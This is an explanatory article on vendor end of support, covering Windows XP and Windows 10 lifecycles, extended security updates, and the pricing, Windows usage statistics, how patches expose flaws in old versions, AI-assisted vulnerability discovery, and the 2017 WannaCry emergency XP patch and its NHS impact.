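# End of software support, emergency patches for unsupported systems, and old AI models

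## What vendor support is and what stops when it ends

Vendor support is the work that a software maker promises to do on a product after releasing it, mainly fixing faults and helping customers who have problems. The promise applies to a particular version and usually lasts until an announced date, the end of support. A system still in use after that date is called an unsupported system. Microsoft ended support for Windows XP, its 2001 operating system, and Office 2003 on 8 April 2014, and XP machines started up as usual the next morning. *April 8 Support Deadline Affected More than Windows XP* (Redmond Channel Partner, 2014) explains that unsupported products keep functioning but no longer receive monthly security updates. Because the products still work, the people who rely on them may notice no difference for a long time.

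Losing support matters because any large program contains undiscovered mistakes, some of which could let an outsider who finds them run programs on the computer or copy its owner's files. Such a mistake is called a vulnerability, and most publicly known vulnerabilities have a catalogue number that begins with CVE. An exploit is code or a technique that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a change to released software that removes the vulnerability.

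Programmers usually write a patch for the newest code first. To protect people on an older version as well, they have to adapt the patch to code that may differ by years of changes, then test and release it separately. The adapted patch is called a backport, and producing backports is most of the work of supporting an old version. When support ends, the vendor stops fixing the program's flaws, most of which were there from the start.

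### Support in phases

Microsoft announces the support dates for many of its products at launch and reduces support in phases. The first phase, mainstream support, lasts at least five years under Microsoft's *Fixed Lifecycle Policy*. During this phase, customers receive every kind of update, can request changes to the product's design and get some help for free. Mainstream support for Windows XP lasted about seven and a half years, from October 2001 to 14 April 2009.

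During extended support, Microsoft still issues free security updates but stops making other fixes generally available and no longer accepts feature requests. For Windows XP, this phase ran for five years, until 8 April 2014. Mackie (2009) wrote in *Windows XP Free Support Ends April 14* that patches would still arrive automatically through Windows Update, but Microsoft would now charge for calls about most problems. According to *Key Dates in Windows XP Life Cycle* (Cherry, 2009), only customers with an Extended Hotfix agreement received new patches for bugs that didn't affect security. A bug that garbled printouts could therefore remain in most copies of XP permanently.

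XP users also had to install newer service packs to stay supported. A service pack is a bundle of accumulated updates, and Microsoft stops supporting an older pack some time after it issues the next. Microsoft's *Windows XP* lifecycle entry lists 13 July 2010 as the end of support for Service Pack 2. A home PC still on Service Pack 2 therefore stopped receiving fixes almost four years before support for XP as a whole ended.

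Some customers can pay for further support after extended support ends. Microsoft (2020) describes its Extended Security Update programme as a "last resort option" for customers who must keep running an old product. It lasts at most three years and covers only flaws that the company rates critical or important. For XP, large organisations could buy a costly arrangement called custom support, so Microsoft kept writing XP patches after April 2014. Ordinary XP users generally did not receive them.

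Other vendors set different support terms. Canonical publishes Ubuntu, one of the best-known editions of the free operating system Linux, and designates a release for long-term support every two years. Ubuntu 14.04 came out in April 2014, the month XP's support ended. According to Canonical's *Ubuntu release cycle*, version 14.04 received free security maintenance for five years, until April 2019. Subscribers to Ubuntu Pro, which is free for personal use on up to five machines, received another five years of maintenance. Since then, Canonical has provided fixes through a further paid add-on, at a 50% premium over the ordinary subscription.

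That add-on covered two years when Canonical introduced it in 2024. Canonical (2025) extended it to five, so Ubuntu 14.04 is now covered until spring 2029, fifteen years after its release. By comparison, XP's owners had about twelve and a half years of free security patches. Canonical's security team backports fixes for critical and high-severity flaws, and for some medium-severity ones. The interim releases that Canonical publishes between long-term ones get nine months of support.

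Some projects fix only the newest release. One is curl, a free program, built into many other products, that transfers data over networks. Its founder writes in *Supported curl versions and end of life* (daniel.haxx.se) that the project ships a new release at least every eight weeks and never patches an old one. Curl has no end-of-support dates, because support for each release ends when the next one appears. A user who asked in June 2023 about the lifetime of version 7.74.0 was told that versions have no lifetimes and that an unpatched copy of 7.74.0 had 34 known vulnerabilities (curl, 2023).

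The word "unpatched" matters there because nearly every Linux distribution maintains its own old curl versions and backports security fixes to them. Two computers can therefore report the same curl version while one has the fixes and the other has all 34 holes. Another post by the founder, *long term curl versions* (2024), on daniel.haxx.se, reports that almost every version from the previous dozen years or so was still in use somewhere. The curl project fixes only its latest release, so the many users of older versions depend on someone else for security fixes.

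### Other ways for a product to end

End of sale is the day a maker stops selling a product. It usually comes well before the end of support, because people who buy on the last day expect years of fixes.

When a licence expires, the customer loses the right to use the program, and often the ability to. A subscriber who stops paying can lose access to a program that its maker still patches every month, while the owner of an old boxed copy has a permanent right to run it even though nobody patches it any more.

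Closing an online service is more drastic than ending support, because the service stops working for everybody. Microsoft's glossary defines this as retirement, the end of a service's availability as well as its support. Deprecation comes earlier and means that a feature or service is no longer in active development and may be removed later. Microsoft does not use these terms consistently, though. Its lifecycle entry *Windows 10 Home and Pro* gives 14 October 2025 as the operating system's "Retirement Date", but Windows 10 continued to run after that date.

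### Windows 10 after 14 October 2025

Microsoft supported the Home and Pro editions of Windows 10 version by version, rather than in two phases as it had with XP. It released a new version once or twice a year, each with its own end date, and expected users to upgrade. The original version, released in July 2015, stopped receiving fixes in May 2017. When support for the last version, 22H2, ended on 14 October 2025, hundreds of millions of computers were still running Windows 10, according to SecurityWeek's *Windows 10 Still on Over 40% of Devices* (2025).

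From that day Microsoft no longer provided technical help, software updates or security fixes, according to *Windows 10 support has ended on October 14, 2025*. The PC, its files and its programs still worked. In *Stay secure with Windows 11, Copilot+ PCs and Windows 365* (2025), Microsoft promised to keep updating the threat information for Defender, its built-in antivirus program, through October 2028. It also promised security updates until 10 October 2028 for Microsoft 365 Apps, the subscription versions of Word, Excel and related programs. The non-subscription Office 2021 and Office 2024 still run on Windows 10, but Microsoft no longer supports them there.

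None of this repairs the flaws in Windows. Antivirus software can often recognise and block a malicious program, but the flaw that let the program in remains. Microsoft says in *End of support for Windows 10, Windows 8.1 and Windows 7* that antivirus protection is not enough on its own.

Owners whose machines meet the hardware requirements can move to Windows 11 for free. Microsoft offers Extended Security Updates to everyone else, and to anyone who wants more time before moving. This is the first time it has offered them to individuals as well as organisations. Enrolled machines get critical and important security patches, but no new features, other fixes, or technical help except with the programme itself.

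The price of extended security updates depends on the type of customer. Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)* lists three ways for individuals to enrol. The edition of that page for the European Economic Area has softer terms, which Microsoft conceded after consumer groups protested. Organisations pay per device per year under Microsoft's *Extended Security Updates*. Schools get a steep discount, as Licensing School notes in *Windows 10 ESUs*.

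| Who enrols | Price | Main condition | Updates end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, most countries | Free, or 1,000 Microsoft Rewards points, or $30 once | The free route requires syncing PC settings to Microsoft's cloud | 12 October 2027 |
| Individuals, European Economic Area | Free, or $30 once | The free route requires staying signed in with a Microsoft account; updates stop after up to 60 days without it | 12 October 2027 |
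| Organisations | $61 per device, then $122, then $244 | Late joiners also pay for the years they missed | October 2028 |
| Schools | $1 per device, then $2, then $4 | Three years at most | October 2028 |

An organisation pays $427 to cover one PC for all three years. A household can cover up to ten PCs for $30, or for free. Every consumer option requires a Microsoft account with administrator rights on a PC running version 22H2, which some people may mind more than the $30. The consumer programme also excludes machines that an employer manages through its network.

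Microsoft has already moved the consumer end date once. On the day support ended, SecurityWeek gave the date as 13 October 2026, and it was still on Microsoft's website in May 2026, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Quietly Extends Windows 10 ESU For One More Year*. On 25 June 2026 Microsoft added an editor's note to its year-old blog post, moving the date to 12 October 2027. Owners of PCs already in the programme did not have to do anything to stay in it. Microsoft said it wanted to give people "more time and flexibility to find the best PC for their needs" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year*). Brinkmann (2026), in *Good News*, suspects that pressure from regulators also played a part. This is plausible, but the post offers no evidence that such pressure was the deciding factor.

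Microsoft made no formal announcement of the new date, so word of it spread slowly. Bissett (2026), in *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote*, notes that Microsoft's official lifecycle table does not list the consumer programme. Bissett's own website, which tracks such dates, still listed the old one in four places for 76 days.

"Unsupported" is therefore harder to apply to Windows 10 than it was to XP. Suppose two identical home PCs run Windows 10 version 22H2, but only one is enrolled for extended security updates. In September 2026 Microsoft's monthly release included patches for two Windows flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and only the enrolled PC received them. Both PCs are past their end of support and neither owner can call Microsoft for general help, but only the unenrolled PC is accumulating unpatched flaws. Its owner can still enrol until the programme's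 last day, and the PC will then receive every critical and important update issued since October 2025.

Support dates also depend on the edition. Microsoft built Windows 10 Enterprise LTSB 2016, a slow-changing edition for organisations, on version 1607. Home and Pro users of that version stopped getting fixes in April 2018, but the LTSB edition kept ordinary support until 13 October 2026. Organisations can now buy extended updates for it too, under the terms of Microsoft's *Extended Security Updates (ESU) available for Windows 10 Enterprise LTSB 2016* (2026). Whether a Windows 10 machine still gets patches therefore depends on its version, its edition and whether anybody enrolled it for extended updates.

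### Terms for AI models

Whether developers owe comparable fixes for old AI models depends partly on what such a model is and who holds it. A model version is a fixed release of an AI model that its developer identifies by a name or date. Like a version of Windows, it can stay in use long after its developer has released a better one.

An AI model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how the model behaves. Training produces these numbers, and nobody writes them by hand, so a developer usually cannot find and correct a faulty line as a programmer can with ordinary code.

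A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and users reach it over a network. The operator can add a filter around the model overnight for all users at once. The operator can also retire the model, after which requests to it fail.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run without the developer. Copies work as long as people keep the files. The developer can publish a better version but cannot make anyone install it, and may not know who has the old one.

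## Why people keep running unsupported systems, and how the risk grows

People stay on unsupported systems because they can't move to a newer version, don't want to, or don't know that they are missing fixes. The remedy depends on the reason. A free upgrade doesn't help someone whose computer can't run it, and another warning is unlikely to persuade someone who has already decided to stay.

### Owners who cannot upgrade

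Home users often cannot upgrade because of their hardware. Windows 11 requires TPM 2.0, a security component that protects encryption keys, and TechSpot says this requirement excludes most processors from before 2017. The owner of a working 2016 laptop therefore usually cannot use Microsoft's free upgrade. According to heise online's *Windows 10 market share rises despite end of support*, people in this position more often have to buy a new PC, which is expensive, than replace parts.

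Chemical plants, hospitals and large buildings depend on operational technology, computers that control physical equipment. Lee (2026), in *Securing the unpatchable in an age of AI-driven vulnerabilities*, explains that the certification of such a system often covers only one defined set of software. If a hospital installed a newer version of Windows on a certified scanner, it might no longer be allowed to use the scanner on patients, even if the scanner worked perfectly.

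Sometimes there is no newer version to install. If a manufacturer closes or abandons a product line, the owner can replace the equipment or keep using it as it is. A building's heating controls may still have decades of mechanical life left, so replacing them only because their software is unsupported is hard to justify to whoever pays.

### Owners who prefer the old version

Mayank Parmar founded the news site Windows Latest and has reported on Windows for years, so Parmar surely knows about the end of support for Windows 10. Parmar uses both Windows 10 and Windows 11 but prefers Windows 10, finding it faster and liking the option to put the taskbar at the top of the screen.

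People seem more willing to upgrade when the new version offers something they want. In December 2025, about 71% of the Windows PCs in a survey by Steam, an online games shop, ran Windows 11. The worldwide share that month, by a different measure, was about 51%. Parmar credits Windows 11's better gaming performance. But gamers also tend to own newer computers, which probably explains some of the gap.

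Cost is harder to classify because it can be either a constraint or a choice. One family cannot afford a new PC, while another could but would rather spend the money on a holiday. The two households look the same from outside, and so does the risk to their computers.

### Owners who do not know

Device manufacturers can be just as unaware of unsupported software as inattentive home users. Most connected devices contain a TCP/IP stack, the software that lets them communicate over a network, and device makers commonly take it from another developer. In 2020 and 2021, the security company Forescout examined 15 of these stacks for its Project Memoria investigation and found vulnerabilities in all but one, SecurityWeek reported.

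Developers had already fixed some of the flaws without giving them CVE numbers or telling anyone, a practice known as silent patching. As a result, neither the companies that had built the older code into their products nor their customers had reason to think it needed updating. Forescout concluded that millions of devices had been vulnerable for a long time without even their vendors knowing.

Copying code makes the problem worse. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned in its advisory *Multiple Embedded TCP/IP Stacks* that flawed code from several open-source stacks may also exist in "forked" versions, which other programmers have copied and then developed separately. The owner of a device containing such a copy can be missing fixes even while the device is still officially supported.

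### How many computers still run Windows 10

The best-known usage figures come from Statcounter, a web-analytics company. More than a million websites carry its tracking code, according to Statcounter's *Frequently Asked Questions*. When someone opens a page on one of these sites, the code records which operating system the browser reports. An operating system's share is its page views divided by all page views for the chosen region and period (Windows Latest, 2025).

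By this measure, Windows 10 had 41.71% of Windows use at the end of October 2025, about two weeks after its support ended, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Windows 10 is falling behind*. Windows XP still had 0.22%, more than eleven years after Microsoft stopped supporting it. Windows 10's share fell to 35.77% in January 2026 and 26.45% in February, according to Neowin's *Statcounter reports massive Windows 11 market share increase*.

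The newest figure for Windows 10's share is 25.22%, for October 2026. *Windows 11全球桌面份额达74.20%创历史新高，全面主导操作系统生态* (十三号胡同, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that figure and a record 74.20% for Windows 11. The article names no source for its data, but its February figure for Windows 11 is identical to Statcounter's. If both figures come from the same series, Windows 10 has lost little more than one percentage point since February, and the people who were going to leave it quickly seem to have done so already.

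Other counts give different results. The security company ESET estimated in January 2026 that 48% of the PCs in German private households, about 21 million machines, ran Windows 10. That was down from about 24 million in August 2025, Windows Latest reported. *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) put Windows 10's share of Windows PCs at 16.9% in July. Germans have been slower than most to switch, which explains some of the difference. The gap between Hale's sixth and the quarter in the October data is harder to explain, but the two counts probably cover different sets of computers.

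Page views are an imperfect way to count computers, because someone who opens two hundred pages a day counts a hundred times as much as someone who opens two. Bots also visit websites, and Statcounter removes the bot traffic it identifies, but the correction can come late. Linuxiac's *Windows Drops Under 60% in Global Desktop OS Share* reported that Statcounter put Windows at 56.55% of the world's desktop use in June 2026. Statcounter later corrected the figure, according to Windows Latest (2026).

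The sharp fall in Windows 10's share in February 2026 is also somewhat suspect. Microsoft says there are 1.6 billion Windows 11 PCs. If those make up 74% of all Windows PCs, the total is about 2.2 billion, and a nine-point drop would mean that around 200 million computers left Windows 10 in a single month. Some of the drop more likely came from a change in what Statcounter's code recorded. heise online sensibly advises looking for trends in these data rather than relying on the exact percentages.

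Even a perfect count of page views would miss many of the machines whose owners cannot upgrade, such as building controllers and hospital scanners that may never open a website. Some Windows 10 PCs still get patches through extended security updates, but the browser data don't show how many, so the data can't be used to count unpatched PCs. They support only a rough estimate of the total. Applied to Microsoft's 1.6 billion, the October share implies about 540 million Windows 10 PCs and Hale's share about 325 million.

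### How a patch for one version exposes another

An unsupported system becomes more dangerous to use because people learn more about its flaws, and vendors unavoidably reveal some of those flaws when they fix newer versions.

Suppose a part of Windows receives messages over a network and copies each one into a space that holds 512 bytes, without first checking its length. A longer message will spill into the neighbouring memory. If an attacker chooses the extra bytes carefully, the computer may run them as instructions. The danger to the old version then develops in four steps:

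1. Microsoft discovers the mistake and publishes a patch for the supported version. The new code measures each message and rejects any that is too long.
2. Attackers download the patch, as any customer can, and compare the program files from before and after. They don't need the original source code, because comparison tools can match the functions in two finished programs and pick out the ones that differ. Usually nearly everything is the same.
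3. One function now contains a length check that wasn't there before. The attackers infer that the earlier code accepts overlong messages, and they write an exploit that sends one.
4. They try the exploit on the unsupported version. If that version contains the same faulty function, the exploit will often work there too, perhaps after some adjustment.

Users of the supported version are also at risk after a patch comes out, but only until they install it, which takes a few minutes. The owner of an unsupported system has no patch to install, so an exploit that works today will still work in five years.

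Extended support can make attackers' work easier. An attacker who enrols a Windows 10 PC can compare its patches with ordinary Windows 10 files to find the flaw in the version that unenrolled PCs are running. The attacker then doesn't have to adapt a Windows 11 exploit to Windows 10, which might fail.

The argument has a limit, because old and new versions differ. A flaw introduced with a Windows 11 feature cannot endanger a PC that lacks the feature. Some vendors also keep fixing versions they have officially abandoned. The website endoflife.ai keeps a list, *Exploited & Unpatchable*, of flaws that attackers are known to use and that vendors have fixed only in supported versions. In 2026, its compilers checked about 98 candidates against vendors' own advisories and rejected roughly 88%, most often because the vendor had quietly backported the fix. The list had only 23 entries in early September,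 although they leave out any case they cannot confirm.

One confirmed case is PaperCut, a program that organisations use to manage printing. In August 2026 its maker warned that attackers were combining two flaws to take over PaperCut servers without a password. The company patched versions 24, 25 and 26, and told everyone on version 23 or earlier to upgrade. In March 2024, however, it had backported security fixes to three older versions. PaperCut publishes no calendar of support dates, so customers on version 23 could not have known in advance whether they would get a patch.

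Keeping quiet about what a patch repairs may not protect people on old versions, because anyone can still compare the old and new code. Forescout found that silently patched flaws "tend to be rediscovered again and again". Device makers and owners who rely on announcements are the most likely to remain unaware of them.

### AI and the supply of known flaws

AI has sharply increased the number of flaws that people find and fix. By mid-November 2026, researchers and vendors had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. In October, Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

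Those patches cover all of Microsoft's products, and many have nothing to do with Windows 10. Still, most of the flaws AI finds in long-lived programs are old mistakes that people had overlooked. Fixing them helps anyone who installs the patches, but it increases the risk for those who cannot, because each monthly release gives attackers more changes to study, and the releases have become much larger.

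Attackers can also use AI to search an old product directly, without waiting for a patch to reveal a flaw. *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a study in which Forescout tested whether AI models that anyone can buy could find vulnerabilities on a small budget. The researchers chose ten TCP/IP stacks, seven of which the company had studied before. They had the source code for some stacks and only the compiled program for the others.

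The system combined ordinary security tools with Claude, a family of AI models from Anthropic. Code scanners first looked for suspicious patterns using 32 rules the researchers had drawn from their earlier investigations. AI agents then examined whether an attacker could reach and exploit each piece of suspect code. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the fault. The researchers could step in to guide the system.

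Testing and review confirmed that 99 of the 312 distinct candidates were vulnerabilities. Sixty-six of these were new, and the researchers rated 52% of the new ones high or critical. Siemens has identified affected controllers in three of its building-automation lines, and other vendors are still investigating. If an affected device is discontinued and has no vendor left, the finding helps attackers more than it helps the owner.

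| | Forescout's 2026 study |
|---|---|
| Automated analysis | About 10 hours |
| Checking the results | About 80 hours |
| AI models, code inspection only | $935 |
| AI models, including tests that ran the software | About $1,200 to $2,300 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 99, of which 66 were new |

The AI therefore cost between $18 and $35 for each new vulnerability. Forescout compares the 90 hours with about nine months of manual code analysis during Project Memoria. That comparison overstates the AI's advantage, because the 90 hours exclude the time spent building the system, and the system's scanning rules came from what the researchers had learned in the earlier work. An attacker starting from nothing would need longer. But even several times the AI cost would be small for a criminal group, and an obscure controller that nobody would have spent months studying in 2020 may now be worth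 studying for a weekend.

The study did not test whether AI can turn a published patch into an exploit, but AI could very likely help. Forescout's system had to read finished programs and work out which mistakes an outsider could reach, and comparing patches takes much the same skill.

### Most flaws are never used

The record of actual attacks is less alarming than the number of known flaws might suggest. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded vulnerabilities, according to VulnCheck figures reported by Clubic, and the surge of discoveries in 2026 has hardly changed that share. Attackers prefer a few flaws that work reliably on many machines, and many others are too awkward or too limited to be worth the trouble.

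But the share of flaws that attackers exploit has held steady while the total has more than doubled, so the number exploited has also roughly doubled. An unsupported system also accumulates unpatched flaws. If each has a 1.4% chance of being exploited, independently of the others, the probability that attackers exploit at least one of *n* flaws is 1 − 0.986ⁿ. That is about 13% for 10 flaws, 51% for 50 and 76% for 100. Real flaws vary in risk and are not independent, and an exploit in use somewhere may never reach a particular PC. But the calculation shows how many flaws with a low risk each can put a machine at serious risk.

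Hale reports that the average Windows 10 device has about three times as many active CVEs as the average Windows 11 device. This is consistent with flaws accumulating, though older computers may also have more outdated programs, whatever version of Windows they run.

### Protection without a patch

Owners who cannot remove a flaw can try to keep attackers away from it. Lee, of Cisco's security research group, recommends finding every old system on the network and isolating it. An administrator puts the vulnerable machine on a private part of the network and allows only a few listed devices to connect to it. A machine that controls a pump may need to communicate with only two or three other computers, so this restriction doesn't stop it from working. The flaw is still there, though, and an attacker who takes over an approved computer can use it to reach the machine.

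Lee is sceptical that complete disconnection, known as an air gap, would solve this for long. Staff and contractors need to move data, so somebody sets up a temporary wireless link or remote connection, which tends to become permanent. An owner who believes the system is still disconnected may then neglect the other protections.

Another option is to block the protocol that an exploit depends on. A protocol is a set of rules for exchanging a particular kind of message. If the flaw is in the part of Windows that shares files over a network, an administrator can turn off file sharing or have a firewall refuse that traffic. This works well against attacks through that protocol, but it also stops people from sharing files and does nothing about a flaw in the web browser. Flaws in a TCP/IP stack are especially hard to block because the stack handles all of the device's internet traffic. The owner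 may be able to switch off an optional feature, but cannot block the whole stack without taking the device offline.

Traffic filtering puts a firewall in front of the old machine to inspect incoming messages, drop any that resemble a known exploit, and let the rest through. In the earlier example, the firewall could discard every message longer than 512 bytes before it reached the faulty code. Lee calls this "virtual patching", and Cisco sells firewalls that do it, which is a reason to allow for commercial interest. The method protects only against attacks that the firewall's maker knows how to recognise, so it offers little protection against a newly discovered flaw. It offers none against messages that bypass the firewall, such as those from an infected laptop on the same part of the network.

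These measures suit industrial equipment because its traffic is predictable. A family uses its Windows 10 PC mostly to open unfamiliar websites, attachments and downloads, so isolating it would make it nearly useless, and a filter would have to judge a much wider variety of legitimate traffic. Lee considers the vendor's own patch the best option wherever one exists, and for home users the alternatives are much worse.

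## The Windows XP patch of May 2017

Microsoft's best-known fix for an unsupported system is the Windows XP patch of 12 May 2017, released three years after support for XP ended. A malicious program called WannaCry was locking computers around the world, and that night Microsoft gave every XP user a patch it had previously supplied only to paying customers. This was an emergency patch, meaning a fix that a vendor releases to all users of an unsupported version as an exception to its policy. Most of the later evidence suggests that XP machines did not cause the disaster and that an earlier patch would not have prevented it, although many people concluded the opposite.

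### The leaked exploit and the March fix

The flaw was in version 1 of Server Message Block (SMB), the protocol that Windows computers use to share files over a network. Version 1 dates from the early 1990s. Windows had used newer versions by default since 2006, but Microsoft kept version 1 for compatibility with older software, according to Kaspersky's *The chronicle of WannaCry*.

The programming mistake resembles the earlier 512-byte example of an overlong message. The Register's *While Microsoft griped about NSA exploit stockpiles, it stockpiled patches* explains that part of the code treated a 32-bit number as a 16-bit one. Sixteen bits cannot represent a number above 65,535, so Windows could get a large size wrong and copy more data than the reserved space could hold. An attacker could use the excess data to run a program on the computer without its user doing anything. Such a flaw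 is wormable, meaning malicious software can use it to spread between computers by itself.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) had an exploit, EternalBlue, for this flaw. It kept the exploit secret for five years, although some of its staff wanted to tell Microsoft, according to a Washington Post story summarised by SC Magazine. The agency warned Microsoft after learning that a group called the Shadow Brokers had stolen the tool, according to International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack*. The Register dates the warning to around January 2017.

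Microsoft postponed its February security updates for all customers, as Trend Micro noted, and published the SMB fix on 14 March as MS17-010. Users of Windows Vista, 7, 8.1, 10 and the supported server versions got it free. Support for XP, Windows 8 and Windows Server 2003 had ended, so only organisations with custom support could get the fix for those systems.

The Register examined the XP patch files that Microsoft released to the public in May and found that the company had built and signed them on 11 and 13 February. It had prepared the patches for supported versions in the same week. Custom support customers appear to have received the XP patch months before everyone else.

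On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and a related exploit, EternalRomance, according to Deutsche Telekom's timeline. Anyone could then download an attack on a flaw that XP shared with newer versions of Windows, and ordinary XP owners went four weeks without a patch for it.

### How WannaCry spread and what stopped it

WannaCry is ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands money to unlock them. It asked for $300 in bitcoin. Ransomware usually depended on somebody opening a bad attachment, but WannaCry could spread without any such help. Microsoft's technical analysis describes a cycle:

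1. A copy of WannaCry starts on a computer and tries to connect to a web address made up of a long string of meaningless letters.
2. If the connection fails, the copy installs a component that encrypts files and another that looks for new victims.
3. The second component tries other computers on the local network and random addresses across the internet, attacking each through the SMB flaw.
4. When an attack succeeds, WannaCry uses code apparently copied from a backdoor called DoublePulsar to start a new copy on that machine, and the cycle begins again.

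The attack began at about 8 a.m. UTC on Friday 12 May, according to MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). MalwareTech is the pen name of Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher then at the security company Kryptos Logic. Hutchins came home from lunch at about 2:30 p.m. British time, obtained a copy of WannaCry and ran it on a test machine. He noticed that nobody owned the web address in step 1, so he registered it. He routinely registered such addresses, several thousand in the previous year, because infected computers that contact them reveal where an infection has spread.

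Once the address was reachable, new copies of WannaCry stopped at step 1. Hutchins had triggered a kill switch without knowing it. At about 6:30 p.m. a colleague wrongly told him that registering the address had caused the encryption. To check, Hutchins ran WannaCry with the address reachable, and nothing happened. When he blocked the address and ran it again, it encrypted the machine. The delay between the registration and this discovery probably explains why British government auditors date the kill switch to the evening.

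Hutchins thinks the check was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run suspicious programs in an isolated environment that answers every web request, including requests for addresses that don't exist. A program can therefore be written to shut down if it gets a reply from a nonsense address. Once Hutchins registered the address, every connected computer got a reply, as it would in a research environment.

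The kill switch made new copies of WannaCry exit before encrypting anything, but it did not unlock any files or repair the flaw, so WannaCry went on breaking into unpatched computers. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) estimated that the ransomware had disrupted a few hundred thousand computers before Hutchins registered the address, and that another two to three million were broken into afterwards without damage. In testimony to the US Congress, Kryptos Logic said that one to two million systems may have been affected in the hours before the kill switch. These figures are rough because the company's own records began only when the address went live, and hundreds of computers in one organisation can share a single internet address.

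The criminals behind WannaCry earned little from it. By late May, victims had made 296 payments worth about $99,000, and nobody had reported getting files back from the gang, according to the BBC's *Windows 7 hardest hit by WannaCry worm*.

### The free patch and the price of custom support

Microsoft released the XP patch "late Friday", according to Morris (2017) in *Microsoft Windows Now Patched Against WannaCry Ransomware Attack*, and at around midnight local time, according to the Financial Times. The release also covered Windows 8 and Server 2003. Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* called it a "highly unusual step" and said the company had acted to protect its "customer ecosystem overall".

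XP owners could download the patch from links in the announcement. For the ordinary 32-bit edition, Microsoft listed a file only for Service Pack 3, so the owner of a home PC still on Service Pack 2 would have had to install Service Pack 3 first.

Until that night, the only official way to get the patch was to buy custom support. MacDailyNews (2017) quotes a Financial Times report that the price was $200 per device in 2014, $400 the next year and $1,000 after that. The Financial Times's source was one person who had seen a price schedule Microsoft sent to one customer. The Register gives the same prices for the first two years of the NHS contract but $800 for the third. The two reports may describe different contracts. The NHS never paid the third-year price because the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled the contract after one year to save money.

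The schedule in the Financial Times also set a minimum payment of $750,000 and a maximum of $25 million. At $1,000 per device, an organisation would have needed 750 XP machines to reach the minimum. An organisation with 50 would have paid $15,000 for each, so custom support was too expensive for a small clinic and unavailable to a household.

Once the date of the XP patch became known, critics accused Microsoft of holding back a finished fix. *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online*, by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had blamed governments that weekend for "stockpiling" vulnerabilities. The Register replied that Microsoft had its own stockpile of patches, which it kept from anyone who didn't pay. The Financial Times reported that free distribution could have slowed the attack. An unnamed government official told the newspaper that Microsoft had made a defective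 product and could "force you to buy a new product". The remark appears in *Microsoft's Old Software Is Dangerous. Is There a Duty to Fix It?* (Roberts, 2017).

Microsoft replied that custom support was only "a stopgap measure" and that it preferred companies to upgrade, according to The Jakarta Post's *Microsoft withheld update that could have slowed WannaCry* (2017). Microsoft also told the Financial Times that a modern, updated system gave the best protection. When The Register asked about the timing, Microsoft's spokespeople pointed to Smith's post, which doesn't mention the February files. Microsoft thus explained why it charged for old patches, but not why it kept charging for this one after criminals could download the exploit.

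The criticism is fair about the spring but weaker about February, when Microsoft delayed the month's patches for everyone. XP users were no worse off than Windows 10 users until 14 March, but they then waited another 59 days for the fix. Some coverage also exaggerated how many people had to pay. The Jakarta Post said that only Windows 10 users received the free fix in March, but Windows 7 users received it too. The error matters because most of the victims were using Windows 7.

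### The damage to the NHS

Britain's National Health Service became the best-known victim, although the attackers had not aimed at it specifically. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2018) describes the effects in England. WannaCry affected at least 80 of England's 236 trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other health services. It infected 34 of them and locked staff out of their devices. The other 46 were not infected but reported disruption, often because they had turned off email and other systems as a precaution or relied on an infected trust's data. WannaCry also infected 595 GP (family doctor) practices and eight other organisations.

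Staff could not open patient records or send test results, and some trusts went back to pen and paper. Five trusts had to divert ambulances to other hospitals. Officials identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at 19,494, using the normal ratio of follow-up appointments to first ones. At least 139 patients with an urgent referral for possible cancer had it cancelled.

The true disruption was probably greater, because officials did not count cancelled GP appointments or diverted patients. The health department did not know how much the attack had cost. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients, but they could only have reported harm that they had noticed and attributed to the attack.

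Before the attack, NHS Digital, which ran the health service's national computer systems, had told trusts on 17 March and 28 April to install the Microsoft patch. It could not force them to, and nobody was checking whether they had. It had also inspected security at 88 trusts, and all of them had failed.

### Which versions of Windows WannaCry infected

Most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had patched in March, according to counts published in the weeks after the attack. Computerworld recalled ten days after it that almost every early news report had blamed XP. That explanation seemed obvious because the NHS still had XP machines and had stopped paying for their patches.

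The antivirus company Kaspersky reported the most lopsided count, with 98.4% of its WannaCry detections on Windows 7. Costin Raiu, who led its research team, told Computerworld that the company had seen fewer than a dozen cases on XP, most of them apparently from people testing the malware on their own machines. Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack* gives Kaspersky's figure for XP as less than 0.1%.

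Kaspersky counted attacks its own software had blocked, so the figures describe its customers, not the actual victims. People who still used XP in 2017 may have been less likely to run up-to-date antivirus software. An XP machine that crashed during the attack may also have left nothing for the software to record.

Even so, these problems would have to be very large to hide a large XP outbreak. About 53% of Windows PCs ran Windows 7 in April 2017 and about 8% ran XP, according to the analytics company Net Applications, cited in the same article. If WannaCry had infected both versions equally easily, XP would have accounted for about 13% of their combined cases. Its share should have been even higher, because many Windows 7 machines had the March patch and very few XP machines did. Kaspersky's figure is more than a hundred times lower.

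The security ratings company BitSight found a less extreme split. Its survey for Reuters, published by BusinessLive (2017), put Windows 7 at 67% of infections and Windows 10 at 15%, with Windows 8.1, 8, Vista and XP making up the remaining 18%. The article describes the sample as 160,000 computers, but BitSight had observed 160,000 internet addresses. Dahlberg explains in *How the Impact of WannaCry Ransomware Was Felt Around the World* that the company then looked at which operating systems people typically used behind those addresses, including on machines that WannaCry did not infect.

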